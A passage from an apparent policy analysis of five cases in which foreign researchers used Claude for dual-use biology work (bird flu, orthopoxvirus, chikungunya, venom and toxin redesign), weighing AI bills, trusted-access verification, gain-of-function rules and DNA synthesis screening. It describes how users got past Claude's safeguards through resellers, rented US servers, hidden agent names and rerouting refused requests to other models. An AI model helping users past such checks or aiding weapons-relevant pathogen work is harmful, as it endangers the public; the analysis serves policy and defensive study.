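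The lack of good tests doesn't justify leaving testing to the companies, because they lack good tests too and have more reason to interpret a doubtful result in their own favour. But a pass from the new regulator would be weaker evidence about expert misuse than the public might assume.

### What Anthropic proposed

In October, Anthropic circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, and Politico obtained a copy. The company confirmed the draft and said it reflected proposals it had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each developer and its models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found that a listed risk was imminent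 would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

The draft would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The draft would also override some state AI laws.

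Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and wrote that it arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it already was. The requirement that a risk be imminent is a particular problem for biology, because a model that can explain how to make a pathogen does not put anyone in imminent danger when it is released. Someone still has to do months of laboratory work. A strict reading of the clause might prevent the government from blocking a model over biological weapons until it was too late.

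By 1 December Amodei had publicly proposed legislation to slow the development of advanced AI, going beyond his September call for the leading laboratories to coordinate a slowdown among themselves. Common Dreams reported that safety experts warned the new proposal would still allow dangerous progress. Casar responded to the proposal with his demand for a ban.

If the fear is of a system nobody can control, Casar and the experts have a point, because slowing down only postpones the danger unless developers use the time to solve the problem. A slowdown would help most if the law specified what developers had to demonstrate before continuing. In biology the extra time would have a fairly clear use, since evaluators could develop the missing tests of the help models give experts. But slowing the next generation of models would not have affected the researchers in the five cases, who were using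 models already on sale.

### What testing would have found in the five cases

Pre-release tests measure what a model can do, but in the five cases Anthropic was worried mostly about who the users were and what they or their governments might do with the results.

The bird flu case shows the problem most clearly. A federal evaluator would almost certainly have passed Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, so the researcher would have had the same weeks of help. Stronger models from 2025 had done poorly in Anthropic's own tests, and Haiku 4.5 may have been too small to need testing.

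The likely outcome is less clear for Opus 5, the model in the orthopoxvirus case. A regulator that tested it without safeguards might have refused to allow its release, and the grant applicant would have needed another model. If the regulator had tested it with the classifier, the model would probably have passed. Most evaluators would want a classifier to allow a grant application about weakening a virus, since vaccine developers write similar applications.

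In the venom and toxin cases, the government could have set a stricter standard that required Anthropic to block toxin redesign for all unverified users. That might well have stopped both projects on Claude, but the same restriction would have applied to US laboratories looking for painkillers. The regulator would have made the kind of decision that Anthropic made alone in August, when it let Fable 5 answer more biology questions. Even if the regulator reached the same answer, this would partly address John Thickstun's complaint that companies make such judgements without democratic oversight.

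Federal standards could have made the most difference in the chikungunya case, where the platform sent refused requests to more permissive models. If they had required every American developer to refuse the same dangerous biology requests, the platform would have had to rely more on foreign models or on open-weight models that people can run on their own computers.

### Duties that continue after release

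Rules on monitoring and reporting address the problem in these cases more directly. SAFE requires incident reports, but their value depends on what counts as an incident. If Congress copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, developers would probably not have to report any of the five cases.

SAFE's other provisions would not cover these cases either. Its liability rule applies to unintended actions that a model takes against third parties, whereas Claude mostly did what its users asked. Its emergency authority is for serious and immediate dangers, and Anthropic said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat.

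FRONTIER might do better, because the House's July text considers a developer's "risk-monitoring" and mitigation of detected risks, as well as its written framework and governance, in judging whether it has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. An evaluator could therefore examine how a company identifies resellers, how long banned customers stay away, and how it handles a scientist who hides the name of a biological agent. The disclosure revealed weaknesses in these areas that no test of a model's knowledge of virology would find.

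The independent monitors that Schiff wants inside AI companies could do similar work if their job covered customer misuse as well as model behaviour. A monitor at Anthropic could have learned of the chikungunya platform in May, four months before the public did, and warned the regulator that other companies' models were probably receiving the same requests.

A bill written with these cases in mind would require developers to report organised attempts to evade bans for weapons-relevant biology, even if no one has been injured. It would also have to require companies to keep some records, because neither government evaluators nor private auditors can review deleted conversations.

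## Limiting who may use AI for advanced biology

In the orthopoxvirus, venom and toxin cases, the classifier flagged little. Anthropic's doubts were mostly about where the scientists worked and how they had hidden themselves. Trusted access addresses those doubts by limiting sensitive abilities to users whose identity and institution the developer has checked. Anthropic and OpenAI both had such programmes before the disclosure. Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official, called for restricting advanced biological AI to trusted researchers and denying it to Russian, Chinese and North Korean weapons scientists.

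### Why a classifier cannot tell a medicine from a weapon

To build the classifier for Fable 5, Anthropic wrote what it calls a constitution, a set of rules about which biology questions to allow, and trained a small model on data based on those rules. The classifier blocked dangerous and dual-use questions, along with a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. The August retraining let much of this margin through.

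A wide safety margin also restricts harmless questions. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a swift backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would hand biology and chemistry questions to an older model. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, Anthropic had accepted "a flood of false positives". Better rules can reduce false positives where harmless questions differ from dangerous ones, as a patient's question about a blood test does.

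Toxins are a harder case because legitimate and malicious users may ask the same questions. Several countries pursued botulinum toxin as a weapon, and doctors now inject tiny amounts of it to treat migraines. The CIA stockpiled saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, for suicide and assassination, and neuroscientists need it to study how nerves signal. Someone who wants a painkiller and someone who wants an incapacitating agent could both ask a model to make a venom toxin act more strongly on nerves. They differ in the dose and use they intend, which a request need not mention.

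A made-up example shows why more training would not solve this. Suppose that one in 10,000 people who ask for help with toxin redesign works on weapons, and that this person's requests read like everyone else's. Reading a request then doesn't change the one-in-10,000 chance that it came from the weapons researcher, so the classifier can only refuse nearly everyone or help nearly everyone. Suppose instead that a check on institutions admits 90% of legitimate researchers and 10% of weapons researchers. About one in 90,000 of the people admitted would then work on weapons, but the check would turn away about 1,000 legitimate scientists of every 10,000 applicants.

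The check helps only because weapons researchers pass it less often than other applicants. If they hold ordinary posts at respectable institutes, they will pass nearly as often.

Anthropic concluded from the venom and toxin cases that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". It would keep classifiers for the most dangerous content and rely on information about accounts and institutions for the rest. It also wants developers to retain enough data to notice misuse. Anthropic presented this as how companies should offer their models, and did not ask Congress to require it.

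In the orthopoxvirus case, an ordinary fraud team could have spotted the suspicious account activity without reading any virology. The reseller opened the account with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. More than a dozen unrelated customers then exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days, and some logins came through infrastructure shared with accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

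Institutional checks look less reliable. Anthropic describes the bird flu researcher as working in a "credible institutional context", so that researcher might have passed a check that only confirmed the institution was real.

### How a trusted access programme works

OpenAI has published the fuller account of its procedure. The company began with a special access programme for selected institutions, and acknowledged in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for people doing beneficial research. By late 2026 it had two main access routes, one of which gives vetted organisations broader use of its mainline models. The other provides access to GPT-Rosalind, a more capable life sciences model that OpenAI launched in April for selected enterprise customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research*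 (2026).

In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the form for the mainline models, the applicant is an organisation, and the named person who applies on its behalf must have the authority to do so. This leaves a scientist without an institution no obvious way to get access.

OpenAI wants to be able to verify the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply. The research must also fit the institution's mission. A request to study bird flu would make sense from a veterinary institute, for example. OpenAI can ask for more documents before or after approval.

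The organisation also promises, partly by ticking boxes, to have channels for reporting misconduct, periodic reviews of who has access, background checks where appropriate, and a named person responsible for insider threats. OpenAI can treat a false statement as a serious breach of contract, but the form does not say whether OpenAI inspects any of these arrangements before approving an application.

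Approved customers may use the models for the work described in their application. Permitted purposes include vaccine and drug development, public health, computational biology, supervised teaching and investors' due diligence on life sciences companies. The venom project's stated aim of finding new painkillers would count as drug development. To reject its application, OpenAI would therefore have to rely on who the applicant was or where they worked.

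The customer must monitor its own users and tell OpenAI within 24 hours about any suspected unauthorised access, misuse or breach of the terms. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data* says the company keeps requests to designated models for 30 days, and keeps content longer if its automated safety systems flag it.

Keeping records for 30 days would cover much of a project like the bird flu researcher's, which lasted several weeks. It would work less well in the toxin case, where the researcher wrote quarterly progress reports. A 30-day record would contain at most one of them, so the pattern of vague descriptions might not stand out. Storing flagged content for longer would not have helped much either, because the classifier rarely intervened.

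OpenAI can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund, and the terms provide no appeal. In *Request access*, OpenAI says that organisations it cannot currently admit to GPT-Rosalind may be eligible later. An approved customer must also cover what OpenAI owes third parties if someone misuses the customer's access in breach of the terms. This liability gives a university a good reason to supervise its laboratories, but a small institute's lawyers might advise against joining.

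Anthropic calls its equivalent the Life Sciences Verification Program. It gives verified professionals Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company developed the Fable models to release Mythos-level abilities more widely, with safeguards that block or limit risky subjects.

The programme was very new when the disclosure came out. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, from 27 August, reported that the first participants had enrolled but that most biologists were still limited to Opus-class models. Five days later, the company released Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In the disclosure, Anthropic was recommending a product it had just begun to offer, so there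 is reason to look for other evidence that such programmes work, although the argument about toxins holds regardless of who makes it.

### What verification would have changed

The venom and toxin researchers got help through accounts that nobody had verified as belonging to biologists, so a programme that only gives extra abilities to approved users would not have affected them. Anthropic would have had to limit toxin redesign to verified accounts. It would presumably have refused to verify either researcher, because both were in regions it does not serve.

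Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application for an unverified user too. Anthropic sends Fable 5's dual-use questions to this model, so in September the company's ordinary service still fell some way short of its conclusion. Restricting all such work would be a large step, because students and small laboratories also ask for help with grant applications about viral genes.

Verification would have made less difference in the other two cases. The bird flu researcher was already limited to weak models, and checking everyone who asks a weak model to clean up data would take a lot of work and add little safety. Unless other companies also checked their users, stricter checks at Anthropic would mostly have led the chikungunya platform to send more of its requests to those companies.

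### Weber's proposal

Weber was the assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense under President Obama, and in the 1990s he helped dismantle part of the Soviet bioweapons complex in Kazakhstan. Under his proposal, a company would give access to researchers it had reason to trust and take particular care to exclude scientists who work on weapons for the three governments he named.

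A rule aimed at weapons scientists would be narrower in one respect than Anthropic's current policy of not serving China at all, which excludes even a cancer researcher at a Chinese hospital. The rule would spare the civilian researchers behind most of the work in Anthropic's 30-day sweep, if a company could tell them apart from weapons scientists.

The US government can help companies screen applicants from known institutions. The Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, includes Russian military biology institutes and China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, and a company can check an applicant's employer against it in seconds. But civilian researchers doing part of a military project would not appear on the list, and Biopreparat's history suggests that some of them would not know what the project was for.

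The evidence about the three countries also differs. In its 2024 report on arms control compliance, the State Department assessed that Russia and North Korea had offensive biological weapons programmes. It raised concerns about China's activities but did not reach the same conclusion. Companies that refused every Chinese biologist on that basis would be assuming that each one posed a risk because their government was under suspicion.

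Weber's approach makes most sense as a minimum. Developers should refuse access to institutions that the government has publicly linked to weapons work, without having to prove anything about an individual scientist. For everyone else, developers need the slower checks on identity, purpose and supervision.

### What US law could require

American export regulations already forbid Americans from knowingly supporting the development of biological weapons abroad without a licence. Knowingly includes being aware of a high probability that one is providing such support and ignoring it. A developer that found a listed weapons institute among its customers and kept serving it would be taking a serious legal risk. But the regulations do not require a developer to ask every biologist for proof of employment, and they generally exempt published information and fundamental research.

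In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the closest thing to a customer identification rule. American companies that rent out computing infrastructure would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers of their services did the same. The department was mainly concerned about foreign hackers who rent American servers. It had not issued a final rule when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, one of the two executive orders behind the proposal. He had signed the other himself on the last full day of his first term.

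The proposal covers rented servers, not chatbots, but it is still relevant to the five cases. The bird flu researcher reached Claude through a rented server in the United States, and the chikungunya platform and the orthopoxvirus reseller also used American infrastructure to get past the regional block. A server company that had to check identities might have turned some of them away. But it would not have known that they were virologists, and people with false papers or a willing intermediary could still have rented a server.

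An American law imposing duties on resellers would probably not worry unauthorised ones abroad much, since they are already breaking Anthropic's rules. Partners that offer zero data retention would have more to lose, and Anthropic says the chikungunya platform's customers kept reaching Claude through such partners after the May bans. Congress could require these partners to know who their customers are and to keep some records for biology, or Anthropic could put the same duties in its contracts without waiting for a law.

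Export controls on remote access are a third possibility. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of restricted technology over the internet as well as physical exports. It mainly concerns Chinese companies that rent advanced chips they are not allowed to buy. It could matter for biology if the department restricted a particular model, but it would not require developers to check who is asking about viruses. Like the bills for federal testing, it will lapse in January unless it becomes law by then.

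The government has already restricted AI models without this bill. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), an order that took effect on 12 June required the company to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards against a cybersecurity risk that researchers at Amazon had identified.

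The order had little to do with biology, but it is the best available evidence of what happens when a government demands a check that a company cannot perform. Everyone lost access, including American citizens. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to the whole industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

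The server proposal, Lawler's bill and the June order all came before the disclosure and dealt with hacking, chips and cybersecurity. A law written for the five cases would have to name the biological abilities that need verification, apply to every developer that sells them, and allow time to build the checks before enforcement begins.

### Exclusion, privacy and private gatekeepers

Trusted access favours scientists at large, well-organised institutions. A major drug company already has someone in charge of preventing insider threats, while a three-person start-up or a university in a poor country may not. Chikungunya spreads mainly in tropical countries, so some of the researchers with the best reasons to study it could find it hardest to qualify. Developers could reduce this problem by accepting a recommendation from a national health authority or an established partner laboratory in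 place of expensive internal controls.

Using nationality as a shortcut would do more damage. Foreign nationals make up a large share of the postdoctoral researchers in American laboratories, and a rule like the June order would exclude them from tools that their American colleagues could use. It would also do nothing about an American who wanted to cause harm.

Scientists give up some privacy as well. Under the general checks described in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor, Persona, holds the user's identity document and selfie. Anthropic can view the images when needed, such as to review an appeal, but does not copy them. A biology programme needs more information, including where people work and what they are studying. A list of scientists who work on dangerous pathogens would interest a foreign intelligence service, and stored conversations might contain drug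 designs that a company has not yet patented. Drug companies therefore have good reasons to want zero data retention, even though it hides misuse.

The companies that run these programmes also have commercial interests. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell tools for drug research, and they decide which drug researchers may use the best ones. Their controls can also fail, and a developer that vets its customers carefully can still overlook the people who work for it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the gap in filtering lasted 11 months and that Anthropic downgraded its February verdict in the risk report that revealed the gap.

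A public body could take over part of the job. The FBI already assesses people who want to work with certain listed pathogens, and Congress could create a similar clearance that any AI company would have to accept. Scientists would apply once and could have a right of appeal, which OpenAI's terms do not give them. However, the process would cause delays, and an administration might use clearances to punish universities or foreign researchers it disliked. Such a body should not have authority over ordinary biology questions, but it could reasonably handle a short list of dangerous abilities.

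### Models that nobody can restrict

No verification programme applies to an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, because the user runs it on their own computer and the developer can't see who the user is or what they ask. Some people already use such models together with models hosted by their developers. In the conventional weapons section of its disclosure document, Anthropic describes a researcher in China who used Claude alongside a model running on an internal network.

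Copying is another problem. Since February, Anthropic had found further attempts by seven laboratories in China to train their own models on Claude's answers without permission. Its research suggests that a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the copied conversations contain little biology, because general reasoning carries over from one subject to another. The copied model does not inherit Claude's safeguards. Even if a company verified every virologist on its platform, others could still copy some of the same abilities by asking thousands of questions about computer code.

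Restricting access protects most when the restricted model is much better than the alternatives. The people in the five cases evidently thought Claude was worth the trouble of getting access to, so being refused probably still hindered them in 2026. Developers can preserve that advantage for longer if they detect large-scale copying and agree on common rules for biology. The June order did neither, and it also locked out legitimate biologists.

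## Rules on dangerous pathogen research and synthetic DNA

No AI company can control how a virologist uses an open-weight model on a private computer, but the virologist still needs a laboratory, samples and trained colleagues to act on the model's answers. Gounder, an American physician and epidemiologist, argued on the day of the disclosure that it revealed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research, as well as in AI safety rules.

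Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, but the research such an application proposes takes months or years. It also depends on people and organisations that a government can regulate, such as the agency that pays for the work, the institute that runs the laboratory and the company that sells the DNA. Rules for them apply regardless of which AI model, if any, gave advice. But a government can impose these rules only on laboratories and suppliers that are within its jurisdiction or want its funding.

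### From the May 2025 order to the July 2026 policy

Gounder also asked why the US government had not already restricted dangerous gain-of-function research. It had started to do so on 5 May 2025, when Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The order required agencies to suspend federally funded projects that might involve such work. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise the rules on synthetic DNA, 120 days to replace the existing policy on dangerous research, and 180 days to produce a strategy for research that is not federally funded.

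The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, quickly announced that it would end all funding for risky gain-of-function research, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. It gave scientists until the end of June to say whether their grants complied. In September 2025, Reason (2025) reported that the White House had missed the deadlines for new restrictions without issuing a policy, and that there were signs NIH was still funding risky virology.

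The policy came on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late, and the White House made it public on 28 July. Cobb (2026) explained in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier federal oversight had relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy is based on the possible consequences of the research.

The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) defines dangerous gain-of-function research by a two-part test. The work must aim at, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes:

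- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
- disrupting immunity or the effectiveness of a vaccine;
- making the agent resist treatment or evade detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing the hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

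The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Federal agencies may not fund work that meets both parts of the test.

The policy sets up a review for less certain cases. A scientist applying for federal money first states in writing whether the project might meet the definition. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. That body can also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders reported no concern. A scientist who fails to recognise and report dangerous results could lose existing grants and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years.

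### Who has to comply

| Type of research | Treatment under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Federally funded, meets the definition | No federal funding |
| Federally funded, might meet the definition | Needs review by the national body before funding |
| Purely computational | No ban, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern |
| Privately funded, at an institution that receives federal life sciences money | Institution must report it each year, but may allow it |
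| Privately funded, at an institution without federal money | Government encourages similar oversight |
| Federally funded, in a country of concern | No federal funding |
| Federally funded, elsewhere abroad | Agency must check that oversight is adequate |
| Abroad, without US money | Outside the policy |

The gap for private research is deliberate, because the president cannot close all of it alone. In a footnote, the U.S. Government concedes that stopping all such research by American entities would require a statute. It adds that a working group will explore laws or regulations, although the May 2025 order had called for a strategy by about the beginning of November 2025. Private laboratories still have to follow some rules, such as those of the Federal Select Agent Program, which licenses work with listed pathogens and toxins regardless of who funds it.

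The exemption for computational work matters most for AI. A funded scientist may use a model to design a new biological agent, and the policy's restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. The White House promised only a group to monitor developments in AI, which Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasted with a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. This approach makes some sense, because a rule against designing anything harmful on a computer would be hard to enforce and would affect a lot of vaccine research. But it means that federal research policy barely covers the design stage, where an AI model helps most.

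### Objections from scientists

*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, reported researchers' criticism of the policy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of risky pathogen research, thought the policy could be too loose or too strict, depending on how officials apply it. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

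There is little evidence for Gronvall's claim about intent. The policy allows work on medicines and vaccines, and *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the federal health preparedness office (ASPR), denies any intention to impede basic research. The chilling effect is still plausible. Huxiu reported that about half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If officials read the definition that broadly, cautious scientists might avoid any research close to it.

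Experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) also warned that limiting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The size of that effect depends on what the review body approves, which nobody can judge before it starts work.

### Missed deadlines

The government had until 18 October to set up the review body. Funding agencies had until 17 November to issue detailed guidance, and officials were supposed to list foreign entities of concern by the same date. News coverage from October onwards shows no sign of the guidance, although an agency could have issued some without attracting attention. The policy is inconsistent about the guidance deadline. Its opening pages allow 180 days, or until 16 January 2027, while its implementation section allows 120. NIH's *USG Policy for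 Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant applicants, uses the shorter period.

NIH wrote that flagged projects would stay paused until both the guidance and the review body existed, so the delay does not loosen the rules. Scientists whose work is probably harmless are waiting for a review that may not be available yet.

NIH is also rewriting its general laboratory safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published on 19 August, proposed replacing guidelines that date back almost 50 years and gave the public until 19 October to respond. The current guidelines cover recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The new rules would also cover toxins and unmodified disease agents, according to NIH's summary of the changes (2026), but would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports.

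### The Pentagon agreement and the abandoned NIH order

Two other disputes over NIH that September had little to do with pathogen safety. The first was over money that NIH will transfer to the Pentagon under their *Interagency Agreement* (2026). The Pentagon will spend it on treatments, diagnostics and protective equipment against pandemic flu, emerging diseases and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The agreement runs until 30 September 2036.

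The text does not specify an amount. Gounder put it at up to $2 billion and cited the agreement to support Koblentz's point that military funding does not make research part of a weapons programme. The money would come from NIH's infectious disease institute, whose 2026 budget is $6.6 billion, according to *NIH to use part of its budget to pay for Department of Defense research*. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, objected that the Pentagon had signed the deal without telling Congress. Her statement, *Defense Officials Attempt to Raid NIH Funds* (House Appropriations Committee Democrats, 2026), came out on 3 September, a week before the disclosure.

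The agreement changes who manages the research but not which experiments are allowed. Projects under it would still be federally funded, so the July policy would apply. However, the policy offers a faster review for research critical to national security, and the Pentagon might request it more often than NIH would.

The other dispute was about control of grants. Borghi (2026) reported in *September 26th, 2026*, a science policy newsletter, that Trump had asked the head of the White House budget office to draft an executive order creating a commission with veto power. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, warned the White House that this would politicise science funding. The White House had abandoned the plan by 23 September, according to Roll Call's *White House drops executive order for tighter NIH purview* (2026). The order might have let officials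 cancel individual virology grants, but it would not have set a standard for which experiments are too dangerous.

### How synthesis screening works

Laboratories routinely buy DNA from companies that make it to order, mostly for ordinary work such as developing drugs or diagnostic tests. Synthesis screening gives the supplier a chance to stop a dangerous order before making the DNA.

When an order arrives, software compares the requested sequence with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code that can contribute to an organism's toxicity or ability to cause disease. A specialist usually reviews any match, which may be harmless because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. The supplier also checks who the customer is, where they work and whether they have a legitimate use for the sequence. It then fills the order, asks for more information or refuses.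 In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Letter to Prevent AI-Developed Biological Weapons*, James Diggans of the supplier Twist Bioscience described these checks as understanding "what you're making and who you're making it for".

The comparison works best for sequences already known to be dangerous. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls DNA synthesis a critical choke point but predicts that list-based screening will miss some future designs produced with AI. Bettelheim and Owens reported a similar warning from researchers at several universities. This makes the customer check more important because it does not depend on recognising the sequence, although it has the same weakness as any institutional check.

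### Was screening mandatory?

No general American law required suppliers to screen synthetic DNA orders. Several suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen voluntarily. Companies outside the group have no equivalent obligation, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Export controls and the select agent rules do restrict some genetic material from listed pathogens, so a supplier that ignored what it was selling would take a legal risk even without a screening law.

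The Biden administration had tried to spread screening through a 2024 framework, under which scientists with federal funding were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. The framework came out of the executive order on AI that Trump later revoked. Trump's order of May 2025 called for a new version by early August, but in late October the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) was still asking the White House to release it. Accounts from June 2026 still described American screening as voluntary, which suggests that nothing binding had replaced the old framework.

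The main bill to make it compulsory is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act. Tom Cotton, a Republican from Arkansas, introduced it with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on 29 January 2026. Cotton presented the bill as a way to keep American biotechnology away from "bad actors" without burdening it with outdated policies, according to his office's *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026).

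Under the bill, the Commerce Department would write the rules. They would apply to companies that sell synthetic DNA or RNA and to makers of the machines that produce it, according to BillTrack50. Covering the machines matters because a laboratory that has one has less need of an outside supplier. PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists the suppliers' main duties as screening orders, verifying customers, submitting to audits and helping to detect orders split among several companies. Penalties could reach $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company. Suppliers would also have to comply before selling to anyone with federal funding.

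The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) supported the bill, noting that many leading American companies already meet its standards. That helps explain why parts of the industry want a law, which would remove the cost advantage of competitors that skip careful screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) counts industry support among the reasons for the bill's momentum, but also warns of regulatory capture. Large suppliers could reasonably support screening and still push for requirements that small ones can't afford.

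In June, OpenAI and Anthropic joined scientists, security experts and DNA suppliers in a letter asking Congress for compulsory screening. Tech Jacks Solutions pointed out that the letter did not ask for any rules on AI models. Anthropic was also asking for federal rules on its own industry that month, so it was not supporting regulation only for another industry, as a cynic might suspect of AI companies. Compulsory screening is a good request whatever the signatories' motives.

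Despite this, the bill has made little progress. AIP's entry on it, *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, lists no action after the bill's introduction. Like the AI bills, the bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### Did the disclosure prompt any action?

No agency or member of Congress seems to have tied action on laboratories or synthetic DNA to the disclosure. The screening bill, the industry letter, the July policy, the draft safety rules and the Pentagon agreement all came before it. The White House abandoned the order on NIH grants after the disclosure, but it did so because senators objected to political control of science.

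Commentators made the connection between the disclosure and these rules. Gounder did so on the day of the disclosure, and the next morning Bettelheim and Owens wrote that AI was testing the patchwork of laws and agencies that oversee high-risk research. A bipartisan bill on screening already existed, but no politician seems to have used the disclosure to press for it. This may be because most of the politicians who spoke up that week were worried about losing control of AI.

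### Applying the rules to the five cases

American laboratory rules would not have applied to the scientists in the disclosure. They worked abroad, at least three of the projects had links to a military institute or state funding, and Anthropic reported no American funding for any of them. The July policy could have affected the scientists only if they had applied for a federal grant or collaborated with someone who had one.

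If an American university had proposed the same projects, the chikungunya application would probably have been ineligible for federal money, because it aimed to study changes in how the virus spreads and escapes immunity. The bird flu work would have needed at least a review if it involved adapting the virus to mammals, and might have been ineligible too. Anthropic described the orthopoxvirus project as an attempt to weaken the virus, which is not one of the seven outcomes, but the project would still have needed a review if experts saw a non-trivial chance of producing one of them by accident. If the aim was to help the virus dodge immune defences, as Gounder wrote, the project would probably have been ineligible.

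The venom and toxin projects would have been largely exempt from federal policy as long as they involved only computer work. The policy would therefore have been strictest on gain-of-function work on viruses, which Anthropic's classifier blocked most firmly, and most lenient on toxin design, where the classifier rarely intervened.

Synthesis screening could have made a difference in any of the five cases only if the scientists ordered DNA from a supplier that the rules covered, and Anthropic does not report whether they ordered any. An American supplier might have refused a military institute or needed an export licence. A supplier in the researcher's own country would have had no reason to follow American law and might have welcomed an order from a state laboratory. Screening would have come too late to affect the help Claude gave, but it might still have kept a design from becoming a physical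 toxin.

### Setting an example abroad, and misuse at home

Supporters of strict American rules can reply that other countries may adopt similar ones. The July policy encourages every country to stop dangerous gain-of-function research, regardless of who funds it, and the Trump administration urged foreign governments to adopt similar restrictions, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. The United States is better placed to ask for this if it has stopped funding the work itself.

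Setting an example has rarely been enough to dissuade governments that want biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and still expanded Biopreparat, its bioweapons program. A norm is more likely to influence civilian scientists, who probably do most of the research that could cause an accident, and the agencies that fund them.

Screening has a better chance of spreading because suppliers have a commercial reason to adopt it. Hopkins argues that if companies must screen to sell in the United States, foreign suppliers may adopt the practice without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand are also working on measures. An American requirement would have little effect on suppliers that sell only to laboratories in their own country, and the scientists in the five cases may buy their DNA from such suppliers.

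The rules also protect against people inside the United States. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. A ban on enhancing pathogens would not have stopped that attack, because the anthrax was a known laboratory strain. Compulsory screening of DNA orders would do more against someone without a laboratory post who tries to recreate a known pathogen with advice from an AI model. That person would have to explain the order to a supplier, whose check would still work even if the model had no safeguards.
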